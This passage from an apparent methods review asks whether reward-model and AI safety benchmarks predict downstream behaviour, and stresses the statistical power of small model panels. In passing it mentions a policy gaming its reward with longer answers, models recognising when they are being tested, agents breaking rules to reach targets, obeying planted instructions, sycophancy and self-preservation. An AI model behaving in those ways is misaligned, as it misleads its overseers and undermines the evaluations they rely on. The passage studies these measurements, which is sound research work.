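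Accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, but some errors matter more in training than others. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed policy gradient training, the family of methods that includes PPO. In their simplest case, training pushes up the score that determines a response's probability at a rate of

(probability of the response) × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

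A reward-model error has little effect if it is on a response that the policy almost never writes. It also usually does little harm if the response still gets a below-average reward, since training then makes that response less likely.

Some reward-model errors even help training. Suppose a policy gives a mediocre response 60% of the time, a bad one 39% and an excellent one 1%, with true rewards of 0.5, 0 and 1. The average reward is 0.31. Training pushes each response's probability up or down according to that probability times the difference between the response's reward and the average. The push is 0.60 × 0.19 = 0.114 for the mediocre response and 0.01 × 0.69 = 0.007 for the excellent one, so training on the true rewards starts by making the policy more mediocre. Now suppose a faulty reward model gives the mediocre response a reward of 0. The average falls to 0.01, and training makes only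 the excellent response more likely. The faulty model is less accurate, because it gives mediocre and bad responses the same reward, but it leads to a better policy sooner.

Shang and colleagues prove that mediocre responses can stall training for an arbitrarily long time, although the proof covers a simplified policy with a single prompt. They also tested accuracy measures that weight errors by their likely harm. These measures usually correlated better with the results of training language models, but some of the correlations were still weak.

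The analysis implies that a reward model's quality depends on the starting policy, so no single benchmark score can measure it. The same errors can be harmless for one starting policy and harmful for another, because the two write different responses. A validation with one starting policy, like those by Frick and colleagues and by Malik and colleagues, therefore tests the benchmark only for that policy, however many reward models it includes.

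### Newer validations

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) reports the strongest newer result. It introduces CARB, a narrower benchmark that tests whether reward models recognise appropriate responses in ten cultures. The researchers started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, as Malik and colleagues did, and trained it with 17 reward models that differed in base model, data and training settings. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO. CARB scores explained over 60% of the variance in the policies' results on tests of cultural knowledge and behaviour, a correlation of at least 0.77. At 0.77, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.47 to 0.91.

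M-RewardBench, a multilingual version of RewardBench, explained less than 10% of the variance in the same results. If the correlation was positive, it was at most about 0.32, and a correlation of 0.32 would have a confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.69. The difference between the benchmarks is probably real. If their scores correlate with each other at 0.5, Williams' test gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the difference between their correlations with the results, 0.77 and 0.32.

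CARB's result shows that a benchmark can predict the results of reinforcement learning when the benchmark and the outcome cover the same subject, but it does not show that CARB can rank good reward models. In Malik and colleagues' panel, which was just as large, a few very bad reward models were enough to produce a correlation of 0.72. A scatter plot without the weakest reward models would be more convincing than a higher correlation.

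Other recent studies claim improvements that depend on small or unusual panels. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can adapt to individual users. Its Spearman correlation with results was 0.26 for best-of-n selection and 0.37 for PPO, compared with at most 0.14 for two rival benchmarks. All the reported correlations are odd multiples of 1/35, as they would be with six reward models. With six, a correlation of 0.37 has an interval from −0.65 to 0.92, and unrelated rankings would produce a correlation at least as far from zero about half the time, so the results give no real reason to prefer any of the three benchmarks.

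*R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasons before choosing a response. Accuracy alone correlated weakly with the trained policies' results on three benchmarks, but a score that also checks the reasons reached a correlation of 0.95 on one of them. This is plausible, since a reward model that chooses correctly for the wrong reasons may fail on new responses. However, the study included both existing reward models and ones that the researchers had trained to give better reasons. If that training also improved the policies, the difference between the two groups could produce most of the correlation, even if the score could not rank reward models within either group.

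Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) used one training recipe with reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The largest produced the best results on ArenaHard, a test of chat quality, but a higher RewardBench score did not always lead to a better ArenaHard score. The policy trained with the smallest reward model tended to earn higher rewards by writing longer answers, a weakness that RewardBench scores did not reveal. Switching from the smallest to the largest reward model raised accuracy on a mathematics competition by about three percentage points but changed coding results by less than one, so a validation study that measured only coding would have found almost no difference for any benchmark to predict.

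## Do safety benchmarks predict other unsafe behaviour?

Safety benchmarks sometimes predict other unsafe behaviour, but the clearest example involves two tests of nearly the same thing. Most of the studies include 5 to 24 models, too few to tell a useless benchmark from a moderately useful one. Several striking correlations shrank when researchers added models. Very little of the evidence concerns how models behave after release.

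### Correlations that changed as the panel grew

Wang and Han examined whether four safety benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that act through software tools, can substitute for one another. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and decides which were unsafe. AgentHarm measures whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. InjecAgent and AgentDojo both measure whether an agent obeys malicious instructions planted in material it reads. Wang and Han ran the benchmarks on up to 22 models from nine developers. Only five models have results on AgentDojo, but 18 have results on all three other benchmarks.

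R-Judge and AgentHarm had a Spearman correlation of +0.02 across 18 models, but −0.64 across the first seven. The result from seven models looked like a trade-off, in which models that were better at recognising harmless records were more willing to do harm. A permutation test on those seven would have given reason for caution, because unrelated rankings of seven models produce a correlation at least that far from zero about 14% of the time. When Wang and Han drew random sets of seven from the 18 models, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, close to the roughly 27% expected from unrelated rankings.

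The estimate from 18 models is also imprecise. Its 95% interval runs from −0.45 to 0.48, and leaving out a single developer can move the estimate to −0.22 or 0.39. The evidence no longer supports a trade-off, but a moderate one is still possible.

Wang and Han also measured capability, as the average score on two exams, MMLU and GPQA. They measured three outcomes: success at ordinary customer-service tasks, avoidance of misaligned acts in fictional scenarios, and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. For all safety measures, a higher score means safer behaviour.

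| Correlation between | Smaller panel | Larger panel |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge and AgentHarm | −0.64 (7 models) | +0.02 (18) |
| R-Judge and MMLU | +0.85 (9) | +0.16 (20) |
| Capability and avoiding misaligned acts | −0.44 (21) | −0.16 (40) |
| R-Judge and avoiding misaligned acts, adjusted for capability | +0.41 (18) | +0.23 (25) |
| Capability and resisting jailbreaks | +0.08 (21) | +0.34 (41) |

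The four correlations that started far from zero all moved towards it, and the one that started near zero moved away from it. Some shrinkage is normal when researchers add models, because they tend to notice the correlations that chance has exaggerated.

Establishing that a correlation has changed takes even more models. Among the first 21 models, the more capable ones were worse at avoiding misaligned acts, while among 19 newer models the correlation between capability and avoiding such acts was +0.07. But the estimated change between the original panel and the combined one, 0.27, has a 95% interval from −0.25 to +0.78, so there may have been no change. Before collecting results for the last group of models, Wang and Han predicted that the interval for the combined panel would exclude −0.44, but it included that value, running from −0.54 to 0.22.

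A panel of 20 models can detect a very large difference between correlations. Among the same 20 models, capability correlated at +0.60 with task success and at −0.41 with avoiding misaligned acts. The gap was 1.00, with an interval from 0.49 to 1.48. Wang and Han did not measure task success for the newer models, so we don't know whether this gap would have shrunk too.

### Why the null results settle little

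After adjusting for capability, Wang and Han found no significant correlation between any of the three benchmarks and either task success or avoidance of misaligned acts. They calculated that 18 models give 80% power only for correlations of 0.62 or more, which agrees with the Pearson formula. If the true correlation were 0.4, a study of this size would detect it about 35% of the time, even though a benchmark with that correlation would rank the safer of two equally capable models higher about 64% of the time.

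The intervals around the adjusted correlations are wide. For avoidance of misaligned acts, the correlation was 0.37 for R-Judge (interval −0.16 to 0.74), 0.28 for InjecAgent (−0.30 to 0.57) and 0.13 for AgentHarm (−0.39 to 0.59). All three estimates are positive, and all three intervals include correlations high enough to make the benchmark useful, so Wang and Han do not conclude that the benchmarks fail. The lack of correlation with task success would be good news if it were firmly established, because a safety benchmark should not simply measure how well an agent performs its tasks.

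Noise in the benchmark scores does not explain why the benchmarks disagree. Wang and Han split each benchmark's items in half, compared the results, and estimated reliabilities of 0.96 or higher. The measure of misaligned acts was noisier, with a reliability of 0.70, which would shrink any correlation with it by about 16%.

### The strongest result and what the two tests share

AgentHarm scores had a correlation of 0.72 with jailbreak resistance among 19 models, after adjustment for capability. The p-value was 0.0005, which remained significant after a Bonferroni correction for all nine combinations of benchmark and outcome. If the 19 models were independent, the confidence interval for the correlation would be about 0.33 to 0.90. But six came from OpenAI, three from Meta and three from Mistral, and resampling developers instead of models widened the interval to 0.17 to 0.97. Given two equally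 capable models, AgentHarm scores would correctly identify the more resistant one 56% of the time at the lower limit and 93% at the upper limit.

Even the lower limit depends on two models that have jailbreak results but no valid AgentHarm score. If both had scored 0.90 out of 1 for safety, the correlation would fall to 0.46, with an interval from −0.22 to 0.90.

The two tests also overlap in content, since both measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests, one through its actions and the other through its writing. Psychometricians call agreement between two measures of the same thing convergent evidence. The correlation is good evidence that AgentHarm measures compliance with harmful requests and that this tendency carries over from tool use to chat, but it gives little reason to expect that AgentHarm predicts other kinds of unsafe behaviour. AgentHarm's correlation with avoiding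 misaligned acts was 0.59 lower than its correlation with jailbreak resistance, although the interval for that difference, again from resampling developers, runs from 0.00 to 1.10.

AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, and OpenAI models graded both tests. Neither fact seems to explain the correlation, which was still 0.67 when Wang and Han replaced the AgentHarm score with a refusal rate judged by a Google model.

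### Is there a general alignment factor?

If models that behaved safely in one way usually behaved safely in every other way, almost any good safety benchmark would predict other kinds of safe behaviour. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, report evidence that they do. They tested 24 models from nine developers on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, such as admitting uncertainty, accepting correction and not manipulating users. About 95% of the correlations between behaviours were positive, and the average correlation was 0.54. One component accounted for 60% of the variance. It was about four times as large as the threshold they derived from random data, so chance cannot explain it. They call it a general alignment factor, by analogy with general intelligence. Only self-preservation was negatively related to it.

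Capability explains part of the correlation between behaviours. Across 19 models, the factor correlated at 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index (interval 0.39 to 0.88). If capability affects the behaviours only through the factor, adjusting for capability would lower the average correlation between behaviours from 0.54 to about 0.36.

Differences between developers probably explain another part. Anthropic's three models finished first, second and fourth, and Mistral's three finished last. The published overall scores have an intraclass correlation of about 0.78 within developers, which is direct evidence that models from the same developer perform similarly on alignment tests. If two measures both cluster this strongly, the 24 models provide about as much information as ten independent models. In Wang and Han's larger panel, differences between developers accounted for roughly 34% of the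 variation in misaligned acts and 57% of the variation in jailbreak resistance, even after adjustment for capability. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that the factor may arise because developers train for all of these behaviours at once.

All 37 behaviours also share a format and a judge, Claude Opus 4.5. Its scores correlated at 0.84 with human ratings on 50 scenarios, but any consistent bias in its judgments would raise all the correlations.

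A larger study with separate benchmarks found that safety scores had less in common. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks, each with its own scoring method. A single factor accounted for 47% of the variance and fitted the data poorly. Three factors, which the researchers named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, accounted for 77%. The correlation between refusal strictness and truthfulness was 0.01. If the 134 models were independent, the margin of error would be about 0.17, so this result is much better evidence of no relationship than the correlation of 0.02 from Wang and Han's 18 models.

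Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also found a trade-off. Two benchmarks that test whether models refuse harmful requests correlated at 0.89 with each other, but at −0.67 to −0.77 with a benchmark that tests whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful. Strict models refuse both kinds of request. Petrova and Burden's judge gave its top score only to responses that were both appropriate and helpful, so a model could not score well by refusing everything. That may be one reason they found a single factor.

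Even a single benchmark may measure several traits. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) analyses HarmBench, one of the two refusal benchmarks that correlated at 0.89, and reports that several dimensions predict models' responses far better than one does.

### Twelve models on four agent benchmarks

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) concludes, more pessimistically, that the choice of benchmark can reverse a verdict on which model is safer. It compared twelve models on AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench, which measures whether agents break rules to reach a target. Agreement between the four rankings, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.10. W is 1 when all rankings are identical and averages 0.25 when four rankings are unrelated. Unrelated rankings would agree at least this well 94% of the time.

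These data are less informative than four rankings of twelve models would usually be. W covers only the 11 models with complete results. On InjecAgent, ten of these never failed and the other failed once in 50 cases, so the benchmark provided almost no ranking. On AgentHarm, eight of the 11 models failed between two and six of 50 tasks, and the confidence intervals for their scores overlap heavily. With twelve models, a test of the correlation between any two benchmarks has 80% power only if the true correlation is about 0.73 or more.

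Grok 4.20 had by far the worst score on both AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench, which strongly affects the Pearson correlation between them. Calculated from the published scores, that correlation is 0.76 for all 11 models and 0.09 without Grok. Li and colleagues used rank correlations and found no significant agreement. If they had used Pearson's correlation, they might have reported that the two benchmarks agree well.

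InjecAgent and AgentDojo should agree most closely, since both test resistance to planted instructions. Wang and Han had AgentDojo results for only five models, and nearly all of Li and colleagues' models scored zero on InjecAgent, so neither study could check this properly.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) estimates how well a model's average safety score would generalize to other benchmarks and to other software built around the model. On a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly), the estimate was 0.25, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.88, based on about six models.

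### The judge as part of the benchmark

Benchmarks can disagree because they use different prompts or because they score the same response differently. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) separated these two causes in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*. They scored responses to the prompts from five benchmarks of harmful responses with all five benchmarks' scoring methods, which gave 25 combinations of prompt set and scoring method for each of 13 open models.

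Changing the scoring method moved a model's rate of unsafe responses more (typical standard deviation 0.155) than changing the prompts did (0.099), although the difference was only borderline significant and appeared in 8 of the 13 models. In the most extreme case, one benchmark's scoring method marked 97% of responses to its own prompts as unsafe, while the other methods marked 12% to 45% of the same responses as unsafe.

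The safest and least safe models kept their ranks under most combinations, but models in the middle did not. One finance model moved across nine of the 13 positions. Three of the models had been altered to remove their tendency to refuse. Including them widens the panel's range, so agreement among ordinary models would probably be lower than the study's correlations indicate. Several of the 13 models are also variants of the same few originals.

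Benchmarks agreed more about some types of harm than others, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.85 for adult content and 0.29 for privacy. Khan and Hadfield-Menell also tested whether different benchmarks' scores for the same type of harm agreed more closely than one benchmark's scores for different types. Four of the ten types passed, but by margins of 0.03 or less, which mean little with 13 models. Privacy, political campaigning and hate failed by much more, between 0.33 and 0.40.

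Changing only the wording of the judge's instructions seems to matter less. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) compares 12 versions of the instructions on the same responses from six models. The average Kendall correlation between the resulting rankings was 0.89, so two versions ordered about 94% of model pairs the same way, on average. Again, the reversals were mostly among models in the middle of the rankings.

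The formula that turns judgments into a score can matter more. R-Judge's headline score, F1, combines recall (the share of unsafe records that the model flags) with precision (the share of flagged records that are unsafe). A model that flags every record has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of unsafe records, π. Its F1 is therefore 2π/(1 + π), which is 0.69 for R-Judge, where 52.7% of records are unsafe. Wang and Han found that five of 21 real models scored lower than this, even though all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some degree.

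The choice of scoring formula can reverse the sign of a validity correlation. Among the same 18 models, R-Judge's adjusted correlation with avoiding misaligned acts was +0.41 when the score was the share of harmless records correctly recognised, and −0.46 when it was recall. Neither correlation was significant, but a team that tried both formulas and reported only one could have shown a correlation in either direction.

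### From test prompts to new prompts and actions

A safety benchmark should at least predict behaviour on new prompts of the same kind. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compares established tests with newly generated ones. For two established tests of refusal, the Kendall correlations with the new prompts were −0.06 and 0.68. The paper reports 190 pairs of models, which implies a panel of 20. With that panel size, the intervals are −0.37 to 0.26 and 0.47 to 0.82. They do not overlap, so the second test probably predicts refusal of new prompts better than the first.

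Predicting a model's actions from its words is harder. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five models harmful requests in ordinary chat and then matching requests with tools available.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe tool use, all harmful requests | Unsafe tool use, requests refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 29% | 23% |
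| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 54% | 52% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 11% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 17% | 13% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 35% | 29% |

The last column is strong evidence that a refusal in chat does not guarantee a safe action. It compares each model with itself on 384 matched sets of prompts, so its precision depends mainly on the number of prompts. But there are only five models for testing whether those that refuse more in chat also act more safely. The correlation between the first two columns of percentages is 0.13, with an interval from −0.85 to 0.91, so the true relationship could be strongly negative, strongly positive or absent.

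Command R's rate of unsafe tool use was low partly because it used a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests. Every one of those uses was unsafe, so a model with the same judgment that used tools more often would have looked far more dangerous.

### Behaviour after release

Evidence about deployed models is scarce. Williams and colleagues study four models, all from OpenAI's GPT-5 series, and their forecasts from public chats cover only three of them. A sample this small cannot establish how well a benchmark predicts deployed behaviour across models.

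The OpenAI study does directly test a conventional safety benchmark. The benchmark uses prompts that caused earlier models to misbehave, and OpenAI reports the results in the system cards it publishes with new models. Williams and colleagues compared changes in these results between successive releases with changes in the rate of the same misbehaviour in real ChatGPT traffic. Across nine categories and three releases, the benchmark correctly predicted the direction of change in 16 of 27 cases. Coin tosses would get at least 16 right about 22% of the time. Simulated deployment, in which a new model responds to real users' earlier conversations, was right in 20 cases. Where the real rate had changed by half or more, the benchmark was right in 7 of 13 cases and the simulation in 12.

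The published rates also allow a rough validity correlation, leaving out one category in which no model failed the benchmark. In the other eight, the four models form 48 pairs. The benchmark ranked 29 pairs in the same order as real traffic, ranked 17 in the opposite order and tied two, which gives an average Kendall correlation of 0.25. The 48 pairs all come from the same four models, so the true value for a wider range of models could be almost anything.

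Misbehaviour in real traffic is hard to predict for several reasons. For a typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, partly because OpenAI changed the model's instructions during that time. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify conversations, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of those from real users.

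Li and colleagues catalogued 40 safety benchmarks for agents and note that the results are not validated against incidents in real deployments. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks, of which 68% use isolated single exchanges and few specify what real-world quantity a score represents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour. For differences in safety between models, the available data support a weaker claim, that hardly anyone has measured how well benchmark performance predicts them.

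Testing more models would not be enough if the software around them also varied. Vishwarupe and colleagues tested three leading models with four sets of surrounding instructions. One set, written to help users check the model's answers, raised one model to the top score on that measure and had no effect on another. The best model under one company's software may therefore not be the best under another's, in which case a benchmark can perfectly match the ranking under at most one of them.

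## How often are AI evaluation papers underpowered?

A paper can be underpowered because its test has too few items to tell two models apart, or because its panel has too few models to estimate a correlation. In surveys of the first problem, between about a quarter and two-thirds of comparisons fell short of the usual standard of 80% power. Nobody seems to have surveyed the second. But of the 14 correlations in the table below, 13 come from panels too small to detect a true correlation of 0.5 reliably.

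### Too few items to compare two models

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, surveyed research on natural language processing. They estimated power by simulating thousands of test results with an assumed true difference, running the significance test on each, and counting how often the result was significant. For example, if 65% of people prefer one of two chatbots, a study of 100 people has a more than 80% chance of detecting the preference, while a study of 25 has about a 30% chance.

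To estimate power in published work, Card and colleagues collected 119 comparisons of accuracy from 14 papers that used GLUE, then a standard set of language-understanding tests. Most of the papers reported no significance test. Power depends on the true improvement and on how often the two models get the same items right, so the researchers predicted both for each comparison from the other comparisons. By this estimate, only 46% of comparisons had adequate power. The real share may be lower, because the predictions came from published improvements, which tend to be exaggerated.

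Small tests were the most underpowered. MRPC, a test of whether models can tell if two sentences mean the same thing, has 1,725 items and could reliably detect only improvements of at least 1.6 percentage points, but the average reported improvement was 0.6 points. Comparisons based on human ratings were no better powered. Among 117 such comparisons from a 2019 conference, 69% used 100 items or fewer, and the most common design had three ratings per item. With typical variation in ratings, a study with 100 items and three raters can reliably detect only differences of about a fifth of the rating scale or more.

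For a more recent picture, Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined two public leaderboards using models' results on individual questions. If σ is the standard deviation of the difference between two models' scores on the same question, detecting an average gap of δ with 80% power takes

N = (2.80σ/δ)² questions.

If two models each get about 70% of questions right and their per-question results correlate at 0.5, the standard deviation of the per-question score difference (σ) is 0.46. The smallest gap a test can reliably detect is then about 13 percentage points with 100 questions and 1.2 points with 12,000.

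The first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard had too few questions to compare 11 of 40 pairs of models with adequate power. MMLU-Pro, a broad exam with 12,032 questions, had too few for 4 of the 9 pairs of neighbours in its top ten. Whether a test had enough questions depended mostly on the gap between the two models' scores. On the first leaderboard, there were too few questions for all seven pairs within two points of each other and enough for all 23 pairs more than five points apart.

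Kotawala put the observed gap into the power formula, so a pair of models passes if its gap is at least 2.80 standard errors, which is equivalent to a p-value of about 0.005 or less. Two equally good models would nearly always fail, however long the test. The sixth and seventh models on MMLU-Pro were 0.08 points apart. Separating them would take millions of questions, but few users would care which was better. The number of failures therefore measures how many displayed rankings lack strong evidence, which is not quite the same as how many tests are too short.

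### When items come in groups

The number of failures on MMLU-Pro rises from 4 to 6 of 9 when Kotawala treats the exam's 14 subjects as clusters. The fourth and fifth models were 6.6 points apart, but much of that gap came from particular subjects. The exam could detect a gap of about 1.3 points between these two models if its questions were independent, but the gap must be at least about 7 points if the 14 subjects are a sample of all the subjects an exam might cover. The 7-point figure is right for someone who wants to know which model would do better in other subjects, and the 1.3-point figure is right for someone interested only in these 14.

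*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) shows how much this choice matters, using a mathematics test with questions grouped by subject and difficulty. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score 99% of the time when every simulated exam had the same mix of groups, but only 58% of the time when the mix changed from exam to exam.

Variants of the same question add even less information. Qiu drew 100 problems from a benchmark that generates many versions of each template by changing details such as names and numbers. One model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across repeated draws when the problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with ten versions each. The ordinary confidence interval was about equally wide in both cases, and with 10 templates it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

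### Error bars on short tests

Standard 95% confidence intervals are too narrow on short tests, even when the questions are independent. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, they contained a model's true accuracy 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. An exact calculation under the same assumptions gives about 77% with ten questions. When a model gets every question right, the standard interval has zero width, so it shows no uncertainty at all. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 84% to 100% for a model that answers all 20 questions on a test correctly.

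With 100 questions, the width of the interval is a bigger problem than its shortfall in coverage, and a better formula cannot fix the width. Many demanding benchmarks are even shorter. Bowyer and colleagues cite a mathematics competition with 15 problems and a machine-learning test with 75 tasks. One reason benchmarks are short is that expert labels are expensive, as with a set of 510 annotated contracts that cost an estimated $2 million.

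Some studies also use too few repeats per question. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) examines audits of the brands that language models recommend, several of which repeated each query five times. For a single question, five repeats give only 15% to 19% power to detect a large difference with a common rank test. Reaching 80% takes 15 to 25 repeats. An audit that averages over hundreds of questions can have much more power, so low power is a bigger problem for claims about particular questions than for overall averages.

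### How often papers report uncertainty

Most benchmark papers give readers no way to judge whether a difference could be due to chance. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The figure is approximate because reviewers agreed only moderately when two of them coded the same paper, but the share would still be small even if the error were large.

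Safety benchmarks seem to follow the same pattern. Of the 210 covered in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, 79% rely mainly on a pass or failure rate, typically reported without a confidence interval. Although 94% acknowledge uncertainty in some form, most do so with a disclaimer that scores may be wrong, without estimating by how much.

A paper without error bars can still have enough statistical power, since a ten-point gap on 10,000 questions is clear without a significance test. Papers that do report significance tests can still be unsound. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found that tests on raw scores from a judge model produce too many false positives. For many measures of agreement with human raters, the risk was highest when agreement was almost perfect. Adding more items doesn't solve this problem, because it makes a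 consistent bias in the judge look more significant.

### Panel sizes in validation studies

There is much less evidence about panels of models. Perlitz and colleagues (2024) come closest to a survey. They wrote that researchers who compare benchmarks typically pick a small set of models arbitrarily, but did not report how many do so.

The table collects correlations from studies of reward models, safety benchmarks and agents. It also includes *RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict the effects of changing a company and compares the models' ranking with one based on real changes. Several studies appear more than once, and some results are included because they later changed or looked surprising, so the table is not a random sample. Many of the intervals are too narrow because they treat the models as independent.

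| Study | Measures correlated | Panel size | Correlation | 95% interval | Minimum detectable correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Refusal in chat, unsafe tool use | 5 | 0.13 | −0.85 to 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Jittham | Initial belief, giving in to pressure | 6 | −0.16 | −0.85 to 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Wang and Han, first panel | R-Judge, AgentHarm | 7 | −0.64 | −0.95 to 0.31 | 0.89 |
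| Frick and colleagues | Reward-model accuracy, users' votes | 9 | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Wen and colleagues | Reward-model accuracy, PPO result | 10 | 0.64 | 0.02 to 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Sheahan and Carroll | Faults in public chats, Petri | 11 | 0.97 | 0.85 to 0.99 | 0.76 |
| *RehearsalBench* | Benchmark, real company changes | 12 | 0.92 | 0.67 to 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Patel and colleagues, execution | Public score, hidden score | 13 | −0.13 | −0.64 to 0.46 | 0.71 |
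| Malik and colleagues | RewardBench 2, PPO result | 17 | 0.72 | 0.36 to 0.89 | 0.63 |
| *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* | CARB, GRPO result | 17 | at least 0.77 | 0.47 to 0.91 | 0.63 |
| Wang and Han, larger panel | R-Judge, AgentHarm | 18 | 0.02 | −0.45 to 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Wang and Han, adjusted for capability | AgentHarm, jailbreak resistance | 19 | 0.72 | 0.33 to 0.90 | 0.62 |
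| Patel and colleagues, planning | Public score, hidden score | 20 | 0.69 | 0.31 to 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Malik and colleagues | RewardBench 2, best-of-16 result | 113 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 | 0.26 |

Whether a panel is underpowered depends on the smallest correlation that would matter. If a benchmark is useful only when the correlation is 0.8 or above, four of the 14 panels are too small. If a correlation of 0.5 would be useful, as it often would, only the panel of 113 is large enough. The other 13 panels have a median size of 12, which gives a 38% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5.

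Panels tend to be larger when the outcome takes few resources to measure, as in the best-of-16 study and the comparison of benchmarks across 53 models by Desai and colleagues.

A minimum panel size would not separate good studies from bad ones. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) does not count a rank correlation between two benchmarks as evidence either way if they have fewer than 20 models in common. Under that rule, the results from Sheahan and Carroll and from *RehearsalBench* would not count, although their intervals exclude all weak correlations. A panel of 20 models would pass, despite having only a 62% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 observations. It is meant for test items, but if researchers applied it to panels, eight of the 14 correlations would have no interval. Readers would then be more likely to take the bare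 correlation at face value.

A shortage of outcomes can also go unnoticed in a small panel. Leaving out two changes at American banks lowers the correlation in *RehearsalBench* from 0.92 to 0.73. The paper calculates its interval with the benchmark ranking fixed, so the interval doesn't include the uncertainty in the benchmark scores.

### The six-model sycophancy study

Jittham used a correlation to test whether models that already judge almost every hotel review truthful have little room left to give in to a user. The result was −0.16. Jittham is unusual in stating how little this shows, calling it "inconclusive, not evidence against the ceiling effect".

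The published figures support that caution. GPT-4.1 initially judged 92.5% of the reviews genuine, far more than any other model, and had the lowest rate of abandoning correct answers under pressure. The correlation among the other five models is +0.54, so including or excluding GPT-4.1 determines whether the relationship looks positive or negative. The main text still includes a general lesson for benchmarking, that a model may look resistant to sycophancy only because it has little room left to agree. That may be true of GPT-4.1, but six models are too few to show that it holds generally.

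### Why power calculated from the observed effect adds nothing

Power calculated from an observed effect, as in the study by Mahbub and Biswas, only restates the p-value. If z is the observed effect divided by its standard error, and Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x, then at the 5% significance level

observed power = Φ(|z| − 1.96) + Φ(−|z| − 1.96)

A p-value of 0.005 always gives an observed power of 80%, and a p-value of 0.77, like the one for Jittham's correlation, always gives about 6%. Every clearly nonsignificant result therefore looks underpowered, even if it comes from a very large study. A study of 150 independent models that found a correlation of 0.02, with the same p-value of 0.77, would also have an observed power of about 6%. But its confidence interval would run from −0.14 to 0.18, which rules out any strong relationship, while Jittham's interval,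 from six models, rules out almost nothing.

Comparing the reported correlations with the minimum detectable correlations in the table above would be the same mistake. A reported correlation exceeds the minimum detectable correlation when its p-value is below about 0.005, so the comparison only repeats the significance test at a stricter threshold.

Card and colleagues warn against calculating power from an observed result. Kotawala also rejects it as a way to judge whether a ranking is true, and acknowledges that, for a single pair, the ratio of available to required questions adds no information beyond the p-value. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a study of language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, takes the better approach of reporting the smallest effects that its samples could detect. With 67 observations, the smallest detectable correlation is 0.337, the same value given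 by the formula for panels of policies.

### Is cost a good excuse?

Small samples often have practical causes. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) recommends calculating sample sizes in advance but acknowledges that available cases, time and funding may limit them. Training costs limit how many models reward-model studies can include. Studies of deployed models face a limit that more funding can't remove, because a developer may have released only a handful of comparable models.

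The defence is weaker when the outcome is another benchmark, because a team can then add models to its panel using published scores. Perlitz and colleagues concede that their recommended minimum of ten models raises computing costs, but point out that most benchmarks already evaluate more models than that. Published scores do not help when every new model also needs an expensive outcome measurement.

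Researchers can justify running a small study when a larger one is too expensive, but their conclusions should still be no stronger than the data support. Reporting a confidence interval and the minimum detectable correlation adds no expense.

Researchers planning with test items can use free tools such as sk-power. *How Many Samples Do We Need?* (Basile, Sarvazyan and González, 2026) introduces this tool, which estimates the smallest detectable difference between models. Researchers still need to choose the right formula. Kotawala shows that a tempting shortcut with three common power formulas and calculators gives only about half the required number of questions, which in one example means 515 instead of 1,028.

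Some studies are too small to be worth running as tests of a correlation. With six models, a study has a 16% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, and a significant result would greatly exaggerate that correlation. Card and colleagues advise researchers to weigh the pros and cons before running such a small comparison.

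## How can a study learn more from few policies?

If the true correlation is 0.5, a study of twelve randomly chosen policies has about a 40% chance of detecting it. Choosing twelve policies that differ more can raise that chance to almost 70%, and measuring their outcomes more precisely can help almost as much. Both methods have drawbacks, and a team using either one learns little about how strong the correlation is.

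### Building policies that differ on purpose

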